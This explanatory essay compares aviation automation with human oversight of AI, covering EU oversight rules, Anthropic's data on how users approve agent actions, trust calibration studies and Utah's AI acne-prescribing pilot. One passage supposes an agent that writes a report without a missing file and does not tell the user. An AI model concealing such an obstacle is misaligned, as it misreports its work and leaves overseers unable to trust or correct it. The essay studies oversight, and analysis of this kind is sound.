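The pilot and columnist Peter Garrison argues in FLYING Magazine's *Pilotless* that people who get used to driverless cars will eventually accept airliners without pilots. One of his least adventurous friends felt perfectly comfortable within minutes of starting a Waymo ride, and he calls this "a triumph of experience over imagination". He expects software to learn from thousands of simulated emergencies, including some that no human pilot has faced. He also expects people to think of aircraft as they now think of lifts.

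He may be right about the long run, but familiarity with one kind of automated vehicle does not always carry over to another. Allianz's Alexandra Wyard, quoted by Business Motoring, notes that driverless trains have run in London's Docklands since the 1980s, yet many people still find fully automated cars "unfamiliar and scary". If decades of automated trains did not make the British comfortable with automated cars, robotaxis might not make passengers much more comfortable with pilotless airliners.

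The engineering behind driverless vehicles applies only partly to aircraft. An aircraft has some advantages over a car, since it meets no pedestrians, controllers keep other traffic away, and engineers can simulate its flight accurately. But if a car's computer fails, the backup only has to stop the car, while an aircraft's backup has to fly it to an airport and land.

Suppose a backup computer fails once in 10,000 hours. If a car needs ten seconds to stop, the backup has about a one in 3.6 million chance of failing in that time. If an aircraft over the ocean is two hours from a runway, the chance is one in 5,000, which is 720 times higher. The aircraft therefore needs a far more reliable backup or several of them. It also has to deal with anything else that happens in those two hours, such as a storm or a sick passenger, while a car stopped at the roadside can leave most new problems to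 the people who come to help.

Pilotless airliners would also have a much higher safety standard to meet than robotaxis do. Waymo's cars have to be safer than an average driver, who may be drunk or looking at a phone, while an airliner would have to be safer than one flown by two trained professionals who already work with automation. Human drivers crash so often that 271 million miles were enough to show a clear difference. If an average flight is 1,000 miles long, that distance is about 271,000 flights. A pilotless airliner would need about 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show that it is as safe as today's airliners.

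## AI assistants and agents with a human in charge

An AI assistant, such as a chatbot, answers questions. An AI agent also takes actions, such as editing files, running commands on a computer or sending messages. Regulators and AI companies often say that a person should stay in charge of both. This person's job resembles a captain's, since a machine does most of the work and a human has the authority to overrule it. However, most people who supervise AI lack the training and instruments that a captain has.

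### Command in the EU's guidelines

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission set up, describe three kinds of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, which is often neither possible nor desirable, according to the guidelines. With a human on the loop, people can intervene during design and then monitor the system in operation. Under the third kind, "human-in-command", people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

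The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, had already called for this approach in an opinion it adopted in May 2017. Catelijne Muller, who led the work, says in the EESC's press release *Artificial Intelligence* that people should keep control of machines "at all times" and decide "if, when and how" to use AI, including whether it should make medical decisions.

The EU phrase "human in command" covers more authority than any captain has. Captains decide whether to use automatic landing on a particular approach, while manufacturers, airlines and regulators decide whether aircraft should have it. The phrase combines these roles, so a company could claim to have a human in command because a manager chose the software, even if nobody could stop it once it was running.

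Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits and to interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. According to guidance from the University of York, people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. The two 737 MAX crews that crashed had full legal authority over their aircraft, but each lacked the necessary time, knowledge or skills.

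### A captain and a person approving an agent's actions

Some agents ask the user for permission before they act. This makes the user look like a pilot in command, although the user's job differs from a pilot's in several ways.

| | Airline captain | Person approving an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Years of instruction and regular simulator tests | Usually none required |
| Independent information | Several instruments, a second pilot, air traffic control | The proposed action, and often only the agent's own account of its work |
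| Time to react | Hours for some problems, seconds for others | As long as the person likes, but there may be hundreds of requests a day |
| Knowledge of failure rates | Certification limits and long service records | Average test scores, which may not apply to the task |
| Responsibility | Set out in law | Depends on contracts, employers and the type of work |

A user who must approve an agent's actions has more time to think than a captain in an emergency, because the agent does nothing while it waits for permission. The crew of Air France 447 had to work out what was wrong while the aircraft was falling. The user loses this advantage by letting the agent run without asking.

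The lack of independent information is a bigger problem. Suppose an agent can't find one of the files it needs for a report, writes the report without it and doesn't tell the user.

When an agent doesn't tell the user about an obstacle it met, its work looks more reliable than it is. A user who is told only that a report is finished has no reason to look for a missing file. People can cause the same problem. The captain who landed the faulty Lion Air 737 in Jakarta did not report that the stick shaker had activated or that the crew had used the cutout switches, and the next crew took off without knowing about either.

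### How often people check what agents do

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with it and with other agents built on the company's models. New users let Claude Code act without any step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the results.

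Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible way to supervise. The figures do not show how any one person's habits changed, however, because people who had bad experiences may have stopped using the agent before their 750th session.

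Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, many users trust the models too little. The company cites an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Few people would leave an agent alone with important work if it failed half the time, so this estimate doesn't show that users were too cautious.

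More recent data suggest that step-by-step approval is a weak safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

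Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests, much as Bainbridge would have expected of people watching for something that rarely happens. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped only six that the automated check had let through, so adding their review to it would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

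The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than programmers with their own work to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an agent that runs with fewer interruptions. It compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The experiment is better evidence, and less careful testers alone would not explain a gap as large as the one it found.

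In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most subscribers. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People seem to exercise more judgement when an agent proposes a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of its plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Someone who reviews the plan and leaves the commands to automation is acting roughly like a captain who checks the route and lets the autopilot fly it. However, Anthropic did not test whether people notice a dangerous plan, and users may have rejected many plans only because they preferred a different approach.

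### Confident wording and longer answers

Users of a chatbot often have to judge an answer by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. In the first of two experiments, 122 Americans read answers to exam or trivia questions, with explanations, from one of three language models. They then estimated the probability that each answer was right.

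People mostly overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, people were more confident in the right one only about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal confidence (the probability a model assigns to its own answer) was higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The models therefore contained useful information about their own mistakes that their explanations did not convey.

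The second experiment, with 179 people, tested the effect of wording. Each answer came in one of nine versions, which stated that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The answer stayed the same, so its accuracy did too. People were more confident when the model sounded sure and when the explanation was longer. But long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, made them no better at recognising right answers than the statement of sureness alone, which was about nine words.

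The size of the overestimate depends on the questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and two of the models got only about half of theirs right. Users who expected better were wrong in this experiment, but the same expectation might be right for the questions people usually ask. The models are also old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, which should bring average accuracy closer to users' confidence. But if a model is right 98 per cent of the time and its explanations all sound equally good, users can have the right level of trust overall and still not know which 2 per cent of answers to check.

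A model could instead sound unsure when its internal confidence is low. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because most knew too little about the subjects. Across both experiments, they went along with the model in 82 per cent of responses. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the person can find a better one or ask somebody who can.

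The conversational style of AI may also affect trust. In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes trust in a person's intentions from trust in a system's predictability. For example, he trusts an airline to provide well-trained, rested pilots without knowing them personally. He expects people to mistake AI assistants for friends because the assistants talk like people, when they are services run by companies. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because the hotel paid the company. In Lee and See's terms, a friendly tone encourages people to trust the system's purpose but doesn't show what that purpose is.

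### Telling people about a system's limits

An obvious remedy for overtrust is to warn people about what a system does badly. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this on 418 people in Britain with an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each participant judged 15 cases, and for each one saw the system's cancer score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. They then rated their trust and estimated the system's accuracy. The best estimates could earn a £1.50 bonus.

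The five groups received different introductions. One saw no examples, and three others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin had not changed.

People who were warned about this weakness trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples (an average of about 0.73 versus 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1). Openness about a flaw might make a company seem more honest or competent, but the examples may have raised trust as much as the warning did. The warned group had also seen two examples, and its trust did not differ significantly from that of a group shown the same kinds of example without the warning.

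It is also unclear whether the extra trust was warranted. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six measures of the system's performance. Only three of the measures showed a significant difference between the two groups in how closely ratings matched performance.

Participants did not become better calibrated as they went through the cases, although the particular cases they saw affected their ratings more than the introduction did. But nobody told them whether the predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. A doctor who later saw the biopsy results might learn much more from 15 cases.

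### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot program in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Patients photograph their face and answer health questions, and the system chooses from eight creams and gels or refers them to a doctor. The program is for adults with mild or moderate acne, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that it excludes people who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system.

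Doctors' supervision of the AI decreases in three stages. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the prescriptions afterwards. After that, a physician checks at least 10 per cent of prescriptions once a month. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes the last stage as a weekly sample instead.

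The number of reviews limits which errors they can detect. The table assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see.

| Prescriptions reviewed | Highest error rate compatible with finding none (95 per cent confidence) | Chance of finding at least one error if the true rate is one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,000 (a tenth of 10,000) | 0.3% | 63% |

A hundred clean reviews could show that a system doesn't make frequent mistakes, but not that it seriously harms fewer than one patient in 1,000. Reviewers will probably also miss some errors. If they notice only half, 500 clean reviews would rule out only error rates above about 1.2 per cent.

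The reviews also measure how often doctors agree with the system. Nolla says they agreed in more than 96 per cent of cases in its internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. If physicians disagreed with four of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 per cent. The agreement rate is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because two dermatologists may prefer different creams and a doctor who sees the system's choice first may simply accept it. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to rely uncritically on AI advice if they had to commit to their own judgement before seeing it. Reviewers in Utah could decide on a treatment before seeing the system's choice in at least some cases.

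In the last stage, doctors may read as few as one in ten prescriptions, so the checks can reveal a pattern of mistakes but protect few individual patients. This is tolerable mainly because the drugs are mild. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using a cream. Nolla must also report harmful effects to the state within 24 hours. Keeping the list of drugs short and excluding some patients probably does more for safety than the monthly sample, which would be a poor safeguard for a drug that could cause a stroke.

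Without the AI, many patients would get no treatment. Nolla says the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and that 11 counties have none. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and he argues that dermatologists' time is better spent on melanoma. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, says AI shouldn't practise medicine alone and doubts it can meet the standards required of doctors. His members have a professional stake in that view, as pilots' unions do in theirs.

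Lazarus (2026) argues in *AI in medicine vs. aviation* that the comparison with automatic landing fails in medicine. A runway stays in one place and engineers know the physics, while a patient's problem can be ambiguous and people can disagree about the goal of treatment. This is a strong objection to an AI system that handles any illness. It applies less to Nolla's system, which, like automatic landing, has a narrow task, fixed limits and a human who takes the cases outside them.

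Lazarus also thinks responsibility is clear when an aircraft lands itself but unclear when a machine treats a patient. Responsibility in aviation can be unclear too, as the 17 years of legal proceedings over Air France 447 show. Utah's arrangement is stranger still, because each prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it, and by the last stage perhaps no clinician has seen it. By contrast, a captain responsible for a flight on autopilot is on board and can take over.

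### Who decides what AI should decide

Trust calibration assumes that somebody has decided what the machine is for. In their October 2026 paper, Benk and Sokol separate three levels of decision. The first is the choice itself, such as which cream to prescribe. The second is how to make that choice, for example by following a rule, taking small steps or delegating it to an AI system. The third is what the goals and options are. Trust researchers mostly ask whether a person should accept a recommendation, and so treat delegation as the only strategy worth studying.

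Benk and Sokol add that an AI system can change what its users want. If someone asks an assistant whether to change careers and the conversation alters their ambitions, no fixed standard remains for judging whether the advice was right. Benk and Sokol argue that better mathematical models of reliance would not solve this problem, because such models need known goals and outcomes, which these decisions lack. They do not, however, conclude that trust is irrelevant.

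Most large decisions include smaller factual questions, such as what a course costs or how many graduates find work. Calibrated trust matters for these questions, because a person can't weigh the options sensibly with wrong facts.

People also disagree about how much control to keep. Muller's call for control "at all times" could mean that a person must approve every action an AI agent takes. The Decoder reports that Anthropic advises policymakers against such a rule because it would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in looser rules.

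The best argument for handing decisions to machines is that a human check can be worse than none if the machine is more reliable and the person is bored or poorly informed. Anthropic's experiment supports this for routine commands. But it doesn't justify giving up the power to set goals or withdraw the system, because testing whether software blocks dangerous commands doesn't show whether it would choose good goals. People can also take work back from a machine only while they still have the authority and skill to do it.

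Goals and tasks are harder to separate when an institution delegates thousands of small decisions. If a state let AI decide every application for disability benefit, each decision would be a task, but together they would determine who received support.
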